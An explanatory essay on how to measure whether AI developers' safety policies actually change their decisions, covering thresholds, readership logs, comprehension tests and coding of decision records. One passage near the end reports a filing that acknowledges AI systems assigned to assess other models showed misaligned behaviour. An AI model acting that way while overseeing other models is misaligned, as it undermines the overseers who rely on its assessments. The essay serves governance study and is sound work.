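# How to measure whether an internal safety policy changes decisions at an AI developer

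## What would it mean for a safety policy to change a decision?

A safety policy is a standing document that sets out how an AI developer will handle severe risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later published a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to turn parts of them into law.

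### Thresholds and the people who apply them

A safety policy operates through thresholds, which are levels of model capability or risk at which the policy requires a stated action. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting rules if-then commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical one. Staff run evaluations, or tests for dangerous capabilities, during development and before release. If the results indicate that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, the model counts as "High" in that category. OpenAI must then have stricter security controls, and it must put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model to outsiders. At the next level up, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate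 at that level.

In September 2026 OpenAI put a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's framework also uses capability levels, along with "early warning evaluations" that have their own alert thresholds. The policies also keep changing. Anthropic's has reached version 3.4, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

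Few people apply a safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose the same risks. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before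 public release.

In both companies, then, the people who decide under the policy also run the business. Without the policy, most of them would still be involved in the decision, with the same test results and many of the same worries, and they might well decide the same way.

### Influence, compliance and effectiveness

Influence has to be defined counterfactually, by comparing D₁, the decision a company took with its policy in force, to D₀, the decision it would have taken without the policy. The policy influenced the decision if D₁ and D₀ differ.

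Complying with a policy is different from having a decision changed by it. A company complies when D₁ is among the actions that the policy allows, whatever the reason. Compliance doesn't depend on D₀, so it is much easier to check. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether the company kept to its policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review can therefore cover whether the right people approved the right report, but not whether they would have acted differently without the policy.

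Suppose a policy says that no model above a certain threshold can go to outside users without filters that block dangerous biology questions. Here are four invented launches of such a model.

| | The company would have done the same anyway | The company would have done something else |
|---|---|---|
| **It followed the policy** | The model ships with working filters. The largest customer had already made filters a condition of its contract, and engineers had built them for that reason. | The filters are three weeks late and the sales team wants to keep the launch date. The launch waits because the policy requires it. |
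| **It did not follow the policy** | The filters are late and the model ships without them, on the planned date, exactly as it would have with no policy on the books. | The filters fail their tests. The company releases the model to 200 vetted customers, which still breaks the policy. Without the policy it would have released the model to everyone. |

An auditor would mark the launch with the contract clause as fully compliant, even though the policy had no effect on it. Suppose a company makes ten in-scope decisions in a year (decisions the policy bears on, whether or not anyone mentions it). All ten comply, but the company would have made nine of them the same way without the policy. Compliance is 100%, while influence, the share of decisions the policy changed, is one in ten. The auditor cannot work out influence from compliance, because a perfect record is compatible with any number of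 changed decisions from zero to ten. Nor does a breach prove that the policy had no effect, as the release to vetted customers shows. The one changed decision may also be important, since delaying the release of a dangerous model could matter more than the nine routine decisions together.

A claim that a policy changed a decision also needs to state plainly what "without the policy" means. It could mean that the company never wrote a policy, that it kept last year's version, or that it set the same threshold somewhat higher. These baselines can give quite different answers. If someone deleted Anthropic's policy the night before a launch, the safety staff and filters would remain, but if Anthropic had never adopted one in 2023, some of them might not exist. OpenAI faced the same problem in defining its High threshold for biology, which depends on the "counterfactual assistance" a model gives,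 and chose as its baseline unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Effectiveness is the reduction in expected harm from taking D₁ instead of D₀. Judging it requires everything that judging influence requires, plus a view of how the world responds. A company might delay a launch by three weeks to finish filters that a determined user can get around in an afternoon, in which case the policy changed the decision but left the risk about the same. Anthropic's policy includes an argument that pausing could even make the world less safe, because if one developer paused while others pressed on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. A company with an interest in not pausing has an obvious reason to find this persuasive, but the logical point still stands, since a hold (a decision to delay, restrict or cancel the training, internal use or release of a model)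 can be real influence without lowering the total risk.

There is little evidence on any of the three. Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these policies uncertain, and they say evidence is lacking even on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Few outside assessments of compliance existed in early 2026, partly because most of the policies were recent and little information was public.

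### From receiving a document to changing an outcome

Several things normally have to happen before a document changes a decision. Researchers who study how governments use social science have been dividing this process into steps for decades. In *If Dissemination is the Solution, What is the Problem?* (1980), the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed a ladder of stages that begins when a report reaches a decision-maker and ends when the problem at hand changes. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (2001), Landry, Amara and Lamari turned a modified version of the ladder into six survey statements and analysed the answers of 1,129 Canadian social scientists. The ladder also applies fairly well to safety policies.

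| Step | Stage in Landry and colleagues | What it looks like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Transmission | A new launch manager gets a link to the policy. |
| Reading | Cognition | She opens it and reads the part on thresholds. |
| Understanding | Cognition | She can tell which threshold applies to her model and what follows if the model crosses it. |
| Citing | Reference | Her launch memo refers to the policy. |
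| Trying | Effort | She asks for a delay on the strength of it. |
| Changing the decision | Influence | The launch waits, and would not have waited otherwise. |
| Carrying it out | Application | The missing safeguard runs on live traffic. |
| Changing an outcome | None; the top of the 1980 ladder | Fewer people get dangerous help. |

The definition of "use" matters a good deal. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of studies on how organisations use evaluations, includes one definition that requires only that people take in the findings, even if no decision or opinion changes. By that standard, a policy that everyone has read and nobody acts on would be a complete success. Readership and citation are worth measuring, since a policy that no one at the company has read or mentions probably has little influence, but they are not enough to show that a policy has influenced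 anything.

Landry and colleagues treat their scale as cumulative, with each stage building on the one below, and they found that the main barrier was at the first stage, getting research to practitioners. An AI developer should find that stage easy. Anthropic's policy, for instance, provides for sharing the company's safety roadmap with every full-time employee. If a policy fails inside a company, it probably fails at a later stage. The cumulative assumption also looks doubtful here. An engineer who has never opened the policy may still be unable to release a model because the release system requires a safety sign-off, in which case the policy has skipped five stages. The survey's "influence" stage also relies on researchers' own reports that their results affected a choice, with no estimate of what the practitioners would have chosen anyway. The scale helps to locate where a policy gets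 stuck, but D₀ has to come from another source.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

A citation in a memo can reflect very different uses of the source. Carol Weiss, who studied research use in the US government, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises them. Later studies often use three broader categories, which overlap with hers.

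Instrumental use is the case most people have in mind. Landry and colleagues define it as research leading users to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise", which is influence in the sense above. It comes closest to what Weiss called the problem-solving model, which she thought was rare. She argued that a commissioned study could settle a matter only if there was a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, a question that information could answer, clear and timely findings, and no strong opposing political interest.

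An if-then threshold can be read as an attempt to arrange those conditions in advance. It specifies the decision, who makes it, and the tests required to inform it. It cannot guarantee that the tests will give a clear result, or that there will be no strong interest in launching. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that fixed capability levels turned out far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Some models came close to a threshold, and nobody could establish whether they had crossed it. When test results leave room for judgement, the decision depends more on the people applying the policy.

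Conceptual use changes how people see a problem without determining any particular decision. Weiss thought most social research worked this way, through ideas that slowly spread among officials, and she called it enlightenment. Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss to educators, also suspects that conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. At an AI company, for example, engineers might begin to ask, unprompted, how far a new model is from a threshold. Their decisions may differ years later even if they never cite the policy, and nobody will be able to trace the difference to a particular paragraph.

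Symbolic use means invoking a document to justify a position already taken. Weiss's political and tactical models describe much of this behavior, including agencies that commission research to deflect criticism. A developer that delays a launch because the model is not selling well in trials could truthfully record that the delay is consistent with its safety policy. The decision record, meaning the dated memos, minutes and messages that document the choice, would then cite the policy correctly even though the policy had not influenced the decision.

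### Decoupling

A whole organisation can treat its rules symbolically. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the classic account by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as the mark of a proper organisation, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. When the official structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation can keep both by decoupling them, which means loosening the connection between them. The rules stay on paper, people do the job as they see fit, and everyone avoids looking too closely at the gap.

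AI developers have outside reasons of this kind to own a safety policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish one, and some now face legal requirements as well. A developer would publish the same document whether or not it meant to be bound by it, so the existence of a policy is poor evidence either that it governs decisions or that it is decoupled from them. The limited scope of Anthropic's annual review is similarly hard to interpret. Meyer and Rowan would expect a decoupled organisation to prefer checks on procedure to checks on substance, but many ordinary audits also check only procedure, because that is what an auditor can verify.

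A policy can also lack influence without being decoupled from practice. In the table of launches, the company that shipped without filters on the planned date had decoupled its practice from its policy. The company with the contract clause fully followed its policy, but it had another reason to do what the policy required.

### Influence without consultation

A policy can also act before there is a decision on record, by changing what a company builds and what its staff propose. If staff know that a model above a threshold cannot ship without filters, a manager may hire people to build filters a year ahead. A product team may drop the idea of an unfiltered version before raising it in a meeting. By the launch review, the filters work, the approval takes ten minutes, and the record contains no dispute and perhaps no mention of the policy. An observer who counted vetoes would conclude that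 the policy had no effect.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making sure the policy gets sufficient resources and checking major contracts against it. Both duties can shape a launch long before anyone proposes a date.

Anthropic's own theory of its policy largely describes this kind of effect. The company calls it an "internal forcing function" and says it hoped the policy would compel it to treat important safeguards "as requirements for launching (and training) new models". The reasoning is roughly that nearly everyone in an AI company wants the next model to come out, so if it cannot come out until certain safeguards exist, even people with no particular interest in safety have a reason to want them finished. The work then gets staff and money that would otherwise have been harder to secure, and the safeguards arrive sooner. Anthropic's post also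 gave the policy outward aims, such as encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies, but the forcing function is the part that concerns decisions inside the company.

If the theory is right, the policy might produce very few holds, so a lack of holds would be weak evidence against it. Better evidence would come from budgets, hiring and the dates when safeguards became ready, compared with an estimate of when they would have been ready without the policy. The theory also depends on staff believing that the launch will wait. If they expect the company to relax the requirement as the date approaches, they lose that reason to finish the safeguards early. Anthropic has changed this part of the mechanism. Since February 2026 it has used a published roadmap of safety goals to try to create the same kind of pressure, and it describes those goals as public targets that it will grade openly,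 not as hard commitments. A team that misses a goal faces embarrassment, whereas under earlier versions of the policy a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the launch. Anthropic considers the original forcing function a success, though it is judging its own policy.

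## Who reads the policy, and do they understand it?

Anthropic's forcing function can only work on people who know roughly what the policy requires. A manager who has never heard of a threshold won't hire anyone to prepare for it. She could learn about it from a colleague, but reading is easiest to observe. Companies usually keep internal documents on a system that records visits, so readership (the share of a defined group that has opened or read the policy) is easy to measure. Understanding is harder to measure, because someone has to write good questions and busy people have to answer them.

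### What page logs record

The simplest measure is the number of page opens. One compliance officer who reloads the policy every working morning adds about 250 opens a year. Search crawlers, link previews in chat and AI agents collecting documents can also load the page without anyone reading it. Counting unique readers, meaning the different staff accounts that opened the page, removes the repeat visits, and also removes most of the software if the analyst excludes automated accounts. But someone who clicked the wrong link and left after two seconds still counts the same as someone who read the whole document.

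Time on page helps tell those two people apart. A 10,000-word policy takes about 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a two-minute visit can't be a full reading. The visit might still be useful, since a launch manager who needs a single threshold can find it in that time. A 40-minute visit, on the other hand, may be a tab that someone left open during a meeting. Logging which parts of the document appeared on screen makes time on page a somewhat better measure of reading. None of these logs covers people who read a downloaded copy or a colleague's slides, or who ask an internal chatbot what the policy requires.

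Searches can be more revealing than page visits, because someone who types "biology threshold" into the company's search box three weeks before a launch probably has a question about a real decision. The policy's owners can also learn which parts staff can't find by looking at searches that return nothing useful. But people who know the policy well rarely need to search for it, so a low count could mean that nobody cares or that the relevant people already know the answer.

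Page-view counts are easy to inflate. A company can email the link to all staff, add it to the checklist for new hires, or make the policy the browser start page. If managers have to report the number to their superiors, someone will probably do one of these things, perhaps with good intentions. If 150 people open the policy in an ordinary month and 900 open it in the month of an all-staff email, that email raises the year's total of monthly counts from 1,800 to 2,550, even if nobody needed the policy more than before. A better measure would count unprompted visits by people working on a launch in the weeks before they decide.

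The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors judge whether a company under criminal investigation had a working program for preventing misconduct. It suggests asking whether the company tracks "access to various policies and procedures" to learn "what policies are attracting more attention from relevant employees", whether the policies are searchable, and how the company confirms that employees know how to find them. The Department describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula", so the guidance does not require companies to keep access logs. It treats access as a sign of attention, which is about as much as page logs can show.

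The standing of the 2024 text at the end of 2026 is less clear. On 2 March that year, Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, still treated it as current. Eight days later the Department adopted its first department-wide policy on corporate enforcement, which replaced the enforcement policies of its separate components, according to Mondaq's *One Policy For All* (2026). The 2024 questions probably still applied, because the new policy mainly covers when a company that reports its own misconduct can avoid prosecution, rather than how to judge a compliance program.

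In December the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance on compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use what it calls "Super Intelligence". The announcement does not mention the 2024 text. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the new nine-page memo creates no legal obligations and requires no particular way of keeping records. In the memo, the department tells companies to be ready to explain how management stays aware of incidents, and warns that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'" don't establish effectiveness on their own.

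### Signatures and completed training

Many companies ask staff to sign or click a statement that they have read a policy. In a later dispute, the company can use the signature to show that it gave the employee the document, but the signature is very weak evidence that the employee read it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), had 543 university students sign up for a social network that didn't exist. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Nearly all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed clauses under which they would hand over their first-born child as payment and let the company share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

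People shopping for real software behave in much the same way. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Staff at an AI developer have better reasons to read a safety policy, because their work may depend on it and they can argue with the people who wrote it. A larger share of them probably read it, but a company can't find out how much larger by counting signatures.

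Completed training is slightly better evidence, since the course at least puts the material in front of people, though an employee can leave the video running in another window. The Department of Justice suggests that prosecutors ask whether employees learned the subject matter, what the company did about those who failed the test, and whether it evaluated how the training affected behaviour or operations. A company that reports 98% completion hasn't answered any of these questions. The question about behaviour is the hardest, and answering it properly takes an experiment that tests whether people who read a code make different choices.

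### Testing understanding

Comprehension questions test whether people know what is in the policy, such as which officer must approve a risk report. They are quick to mark and can identify people who have never looked at the policy. But someone can remember the officer's title without being able to apply the policy's thresholds to a model, and anyone with the policy open can copy the answer.

A scenario test gives people a case and asks what the policy requires. For example, a model might score just below a threshold on two tests and just above it on a third, after the sales team has promised it to a customer for Friday. The person has to say whether the model has crossed the threshold, what must happen before Friday, and who decides. This tests something much closer to the understanding people need when they make a decision.

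Fair scenarios are difficult to write because some realistic cases may have no agreed answer, as with the Anthropic models that came close to a threshold. The people who own the policy should each answer every case independently before they give it to anyone else. If they disagree, the policy has a problem, and it would be wrong to mark staff down for it. Some cases should also have "go ahead" as the correct answer. Otherwise, people who recognise a safety test can pass by choosing the most cautious option every time. Even a good scenario test leaves out the pressure of a real launch, when the person who knows the answer may have to give it to an impatient superior.

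The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released in July 2025, covers whether staff understand a developer's safety policy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, developers that sign it commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". One of the measure's seven example indicators is that anonymous surveys find that staff "understand the Signatory's Framework", meaning the developer's safety policy. The same surveys would show whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them.

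The survey is only an example, so a developer could meet the commitment without running one. The European Commission also doesn't specify how to establish that staff understand the framework. Asking them is unreliable, because a manager who has misread a threshold will sincerely report that she understands it. Adding two or three short scenarios to the same anonymous survey would take little work and give much better evidence.

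### Whose reading counts

The denominator for all these measures should usually be the number of people who make in-scope decisions or prepare them, for example by running the evaluations, drafting the launch memo or proposing the date. Companies will find it easier to use the total number of staff, but most employees at a large AI developer never make or prepare an in-scope decision. It may be good for the culture if recruiters and accountants read the safety policy, but their reading has little direct bearing on whether a model ships.

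At a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, 500 (25%) have opened the safety policy at some time. Of the 60 people who made or prepared in-scope decisions over the past year, 24 (40%) had opened the current version and 15 (25%) passed a scenario test.

The two figures of 25% are unrelated. Company-wide readership could be 25% whether all or none of the 60 had opened the policy. The company could double it to 50% by persuading 500 more people to click a link, without reaching any more decision-makers. Similarly, if only 20 of the 60 took the test, the company could truthfully announce that 75% of participants passed, even though only a quarter of the group had shown that they understood the policy.

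What the 15 passes show also depends on how easy the test is to pass by guessing. Suppose it had five cases, each with a choice between "hold" and "proceed", and a pass mark of four. Someone guessing at random would pass with a probability of 6/32, or about 19%, so 60 people guessing would produce about 11 passes, which is not far below 15. Guessing would work far less often if the test asked people to choose among several actions and name the rule that applies.

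Existing guidance can help with drawing up the list of 60. The Department of Justice singles out "gatekeepers", such as people with approval authority, and suggests asking what training they have had and whether they know when and how to escalate concerns. Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's Code divides responsibility for risk among several roles, including a board committee that oversees the process, executives such as the heads of research and product, the operational managers under them, a chief risk officer or similar, and internal auditors. These roles are a good place to start, but a list of people with formal responsibility for risk could miss others who shape the decision, such as a sales lead who promises a customer a launch date.

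The safer method is to start by listing the past year's in-scope decisions and everyone who prepared or approved each one. The analyst should do this before looking at the reading logs. Otherwise, the company could improve its figures by later deciding that only the safety team counts. She also should not take names from memos that cite the policy, because people who cite it are more likely to have read it.

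A count of readers should also record which version each person read. Someone who last read Anthropic's policy in 2023 may not know how much its launch requirements have changed since, so counting everyone who has ever opened any version overstates how many people know the current rules. The European Code makes it possible to count readers by version, because it requires a version number, a date and a log of changes for each update. But if only readers of the latest version count, readership drops to zero on the day of every update, even one that corrects a spelling mistake. A sensible compromise would be to reset the count only for changes that could affect a decision, and to let people who knew the previous version read just the change log.

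The reading also has to come before the decision. A launch manager who first opened the policy the day after a launch counts as a reader of the current version, but the policy could not have informed her advice on that launch.

### Staff privacy

Matching readers to decisions requires a log of names. Unlike total page counts, such a log could discourage the reporting that the policy is supposed to support. An employee who repeatedly opens the section on reporting violations, or searches for the whistleblower procedure, may be preparing to raise a concern. If his manager can see that in the log, he may decide not to look. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's practices "tend to chill" reports of misconduct, and a log of this kind could well do so.

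A company can reduce the danger by giving the named logs to a small group outside the staff's line of management, such as internal audit, which matches them to the list of decision-makers and passes on only totals. It can also leave the pages on reporting concerns out of the logs. Anonymous surveys can expose people too. If results come out by team and a team has three members, everyone can guess who gave the unusual answer, so the company should combine teams until each group is reasonably large. This loses some detail about where understanding is poor, but people who expect their manager to identify them will probably give answers that feel safe to them anyway.

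### Why a few readers may be enough

*Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) examined 1,611 World Bank policy reports from 2008 to 2012, mostly analysis and advice for governments. More than 31% had no downloads, and almost 87% had no citations. About 13% had at least 250 downloads. Adam Wagstaff had earlier found an average of 123 downloads across 799 of the Bank's reports, but an average can be that high even if many of the reports were never opened.

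In *Of report downloads and impact*, a post on the World Bank's blog, Merrell Tuck-Primdahl responded to some press coverage that had concluded nobody used most of the Bank's reports. Tuck-Primdahl pointed out that the study covered downloads from only one database. The Bank delivered the reports directly to the governments that had commissioned them, and staff often emailed them or handed out printed copies. A second online repository had recorded more than 3 million downloads of the Bank's documents in two years. Some of the unread reports had become public only under the Bank's rules on access to information and were never meant for a wide audience.

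The reply also cites a survey in which most government counterparts considered this work effective and more than three quarters of the reports were said to have led to changes in policies, regulations or institutions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the respondents worked with the Bank and the figure comes with no estimate of what their governments would have done without the reports. But the reply's basic objection is right. A report on schools for one education ministry can achieve its purpose even if its only reader is the official who decides.

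A safety policy can work in the same way. A few specialists may know it thoroughly and bring it into each decision, while their colleagues know only that they must consult them. In the invented company, 15 of the 60 decision-makers understand the policy. If each decision involves four of the 60, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them understands the policy is about 69%:

1 − (45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57) ≈ 0.69

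Companies don't assign people to decisions at random, and how they assign them can matter more than how many understand the policy. If a two-person review team must approve every launch and both reviewers passed the test, every launch involves someone who understands the policy, even though only 25% of the group does. If all 15 people who passed are on the same team and that team joins one decision in five, four in five decisions are made without anyone who understands the policy.

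The share of in-scope decisions that involve at least one person who understands the policy is a more useful number than the share of people who have read it. It still measures only whether the policy had a chance to influence a decision, because that person may stay silent or lose the argument. A low share is more worrying than low overall readership. If nobody who prepared or approved a launch understood the policy, and no release system or checklist applied it for them, the policy could have influenced that launch only through earlier choices, such as hiring the people who built the safeguards.

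## Who cites the policy when decisions are made?

A launch manager may understand the policy but never mention it in a launch meeting. The most direct written sign that someone raised it is a citation, meaning an explicit reference to the policy in a decision record. Citations are more informative than page views because each one belongs to a particular decision. But a raw count is easy to misread, and most of the work in measuring citations is choosing what to compare the count with.

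### Building the measure

The analyst starts by listing every decision of certain kinds made in a fixed period, such as all decisions last year to release a model, give staff access to it, change its filters or exempt a customer from them. She should take the list from systems that log decisions for other reasons, such as the release tool and the calendar of approval meetings. If she instead builds the list by searching for the policy's name, it will include only decisions that cite the policy and miss those that should have cited it but didn't.

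Small decisions belong on the list too. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it reported shortfalls including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests run without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An analyst who read only launch memos might miss both, and could miss larger matters as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an arrangement that lasted eleven months. If someone chose that setting, the choice was in scope, but the analyst would have listed it only if they were including changes to how filters are configured.

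Next, two people mark which decisions are in scope without knowing whether anyone mentioned the policy. They work from short descriptions of the model, the proposed change, the users, the date and the test results. A colleague prepares these descriptions and removes all references to the policy. Otherwise, a memo that quotes a threshold will look more relevant to the policy than one that doesn't, even if the launches are identical.

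Checking a decision against the policy also requires the version in force that day. Four versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and the last of them revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The same launch could fall under different rules in April and in June. A finding that a model is below a threshold should count as an in-scope decision, because it determines whether the stricter requirements apply.

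The analyst then searches the records of every decision on the list, including those marked out of scope, for the policy's name and abbreviations, the names of its thresholds, and the reports and officer roles it creates. She should also read some records in full, since people write things like "we can't ship until the filters pass" without naming the rule. That sentence isn't a citation under the strict definition, but she can record it separately as an implied reference.

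For each citation, the coders record four things.

| Item | Possible codes | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Safety staff; product or sales staff; an executive; a template or AI writing tool | Safety staff mention the policy as part of their job. A sales lead who raises it is doing something less routine. |
| Date | Before the choice; after it; unclear | Words added afterwards can't have influenced the choice, unless they report an earlier conversation. |
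| Clause | A specific requirement, with its version; the policy in general | Someone can check whether a named clause applies. "In line with our safety policy" gives them nothing to check. |
| Role | Ruled an option out; supported a choice already made; formality | A citation that ruled an option out is the kind that could go with a changed decision. |

The decision date is the hardest to determine, because people often make a choice well before they formally approve it. Coders should look for the earliest message that treats the decision as made, such as an email promising a customer a launch date, and compare its date with the memo's edit history.

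A citation should count as ruling an option out only if the option was still open beforehand, somebody gave the policy as a reason against it, and the company then dropped it. The coders should also note whether the policy's influence made the company more or less careful. For example, somebody could cite the policy by saying "The policy doesn't require this below the threshold" and end discussion of a safeguard the team had planned to build, which would make the company less careful.

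### A worked example

Suppose an analyst at a company lists 200 decisions from the past year, and the blind reviewers mark 80 of them as in scope. The records of 52 decisions cite the policy, and 40 of those are in scope. In 30 of the 40, someone added the citation after the choice was recorded. The other ten cited the policy earlier, and four of those decisions changed to a different option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
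|---|---|---|
| Headline citation rate | 52 / 200 | 26% |
| In-scope citation rate | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| In-scope decisions with a citation before the choice | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Rate of visible change | 4 / 80 | 5% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The headline rate is the least useful because it depends heavily on how many routine decisions are on the list. If the analyst had left out the 120 out-of-scope decisions, the rate would have risen from 26% to 50% without anyone behaving differently.

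The 50% figure shows that people often connect the policy with the decisions it covers, though usually too late to affect them. Some of the 30 late citations may accurately record earlier reasoning. For example, a team might discuss a threshold on Monday, make its choice that afternoon and write up the reasons on Thursday. Others may be symbolic use. The written record often isn't enough to tell the two apart, but asking the people involved within a few days might be.

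The 40 in-scope decisions that don't cite the policy deserve as much attention as the 40 that do. In some, a release system may have applied the policy automatically, and in others, perhaps nobody thought of it.

Four cases is also a very small number. Reclassifying one would move the rate of visible change by 1.25 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 6.25% the following year would be weak evidence of a real change.

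### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the records independently, because several of these codes require judgement. The simplest check is the share of items on which they agree, but this can look high by accident when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

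Suppose each reviewer marks 80 of the 200 decisions as in scope, and they agree on 180, or 90%. Two people who each chose 40% of the decisions at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79, which most researchers would consider good.

Now suppose the same two people decide which of the 40 in-scope citations went with a changed option. Each picks four, but only two of their picks are the same. They again agree on 36 of 40, or 90%, but chance agreement is now 82% (0.1² + 0.9²), so kappa falls to about 0.44. Both coders would report a visible-change rate of 5%, even though each counted two cases that the other did not. The sensible response is to write a clearer rule, discuss the disputed cases, and publish the range, which here runs from two cases if both coders must agree to six if one is enough.

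### Language models as coders

A company that makes thousands of in-scope decisions a year will probably want a language model to do the first reading. The model can search long message threads for indirect references that a keyword search would miss, and apply the same instructions to every record. It should return the exact passage supporting each code so a person can check the code quickly.

Checking only the citations that the model found catches false alarms, but finding the ones it missed requires reading records where it reported none. In the example, that would be 148 of the 200 records. If a person reads a random 37 of those and finds one missed citation, the best estimate is that the model missed four in all, which would bring the total from 52 to 56. With a sample this small, the real number missed could be anywhere from one to about twenty.

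People should code a random sample before they see the model's answers, since it is easy to go along with a confident explanation. They should also code every apparent case of visible change themselves, because these cases are few and the result depends on them. The analyst should use the same model version throughout, or recode the old records with the new one if she switches. Otherwise the change of model could look like a trend in staff behaviour.

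A developer will often use its own model to judge how well the company follows its own rules. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of a planned share offering. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have shown misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what their developers intended. Classifying memos is much less delicate than judging whether another model is safe, but that history is a good reason to keep people checking the results.

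### When citation and influence come apart

A policy can appear in the record of a decision it didn't change. This is most obvious with late citations, but early ones can mislead too. Suppose a manager cites the policy on Monday as a reason to delay, but the company delays because its largest customer complained that morning. All the codes would indicate that the policy influenced the decision. Finding out whether the policy caused a particular delay requires a separate investigation of that decision.

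Counting citations can also understate the policy's influence, and this error is harder to see in the records than overstatement. If the policy has already led a team to build its filters early or drop a risky idea, nobody needs to cite it at the launch review.

Suppose investigators established the true cause of all 80 in-scope decisions. They might find that the policy caused three of the four visible changes and a customer caused the fourth. They might also find that the policy changed nine other decisions without being cited early. The policy would then have changed 12 of the 80 decisions, or 15%. The citation measure would give only 5%, because it misses those nine decisions and wrongly counts the customer's change. The same 5% would be too high if all four visible changes had other causes and the policy had changed no other decisions.

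Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. If citations that rule out options fall from eight a year to two, staff may have stopped caring about the policy, or they may have learned to propose only what it allows. The dates when safeguards became ready can help tell the two apart, as they can with a lack of holds.

### Testimony from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy released in February 2026, has given a first-hand account of staff citing a safety document while a decision was still open. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections against help with chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, it wrote a safeguards report, which Karnofsky worked on, to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met its own standard. He wrote in February 2026 that he had since seen many decisions about changing the filters or exempting particular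 users from them, and that people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thought this discouraged changes that would raise the risk but didn't rule them out.

This is useful testimony, since few people could have watched so many of these discussions. But he doesn't say how many decisions were involved or how many changes staff dropped. Advising on the policy was his job, so colleagues may have been more likely to mention the report when he was in the room. The observation also supports the approach he was defending, in which having to explain a decision publicly partly achieves what fixed requirements were supposed to achieve. Still, he doesn't seem to have listed only successes. He volunteered several things that don't flatter the old policy, including that he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous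 capabilities it named, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

The remark he describes is also awkward to code. It refers to a report, so a search for the policy's name would miss it. It comes before the decision, which is the right time, but it makes one option harder to defend rather than ruling it out or supporting a choice already made. A good coding scheme should probably have a fourth role for such remarks, because they can change a decision without forbidding any option.

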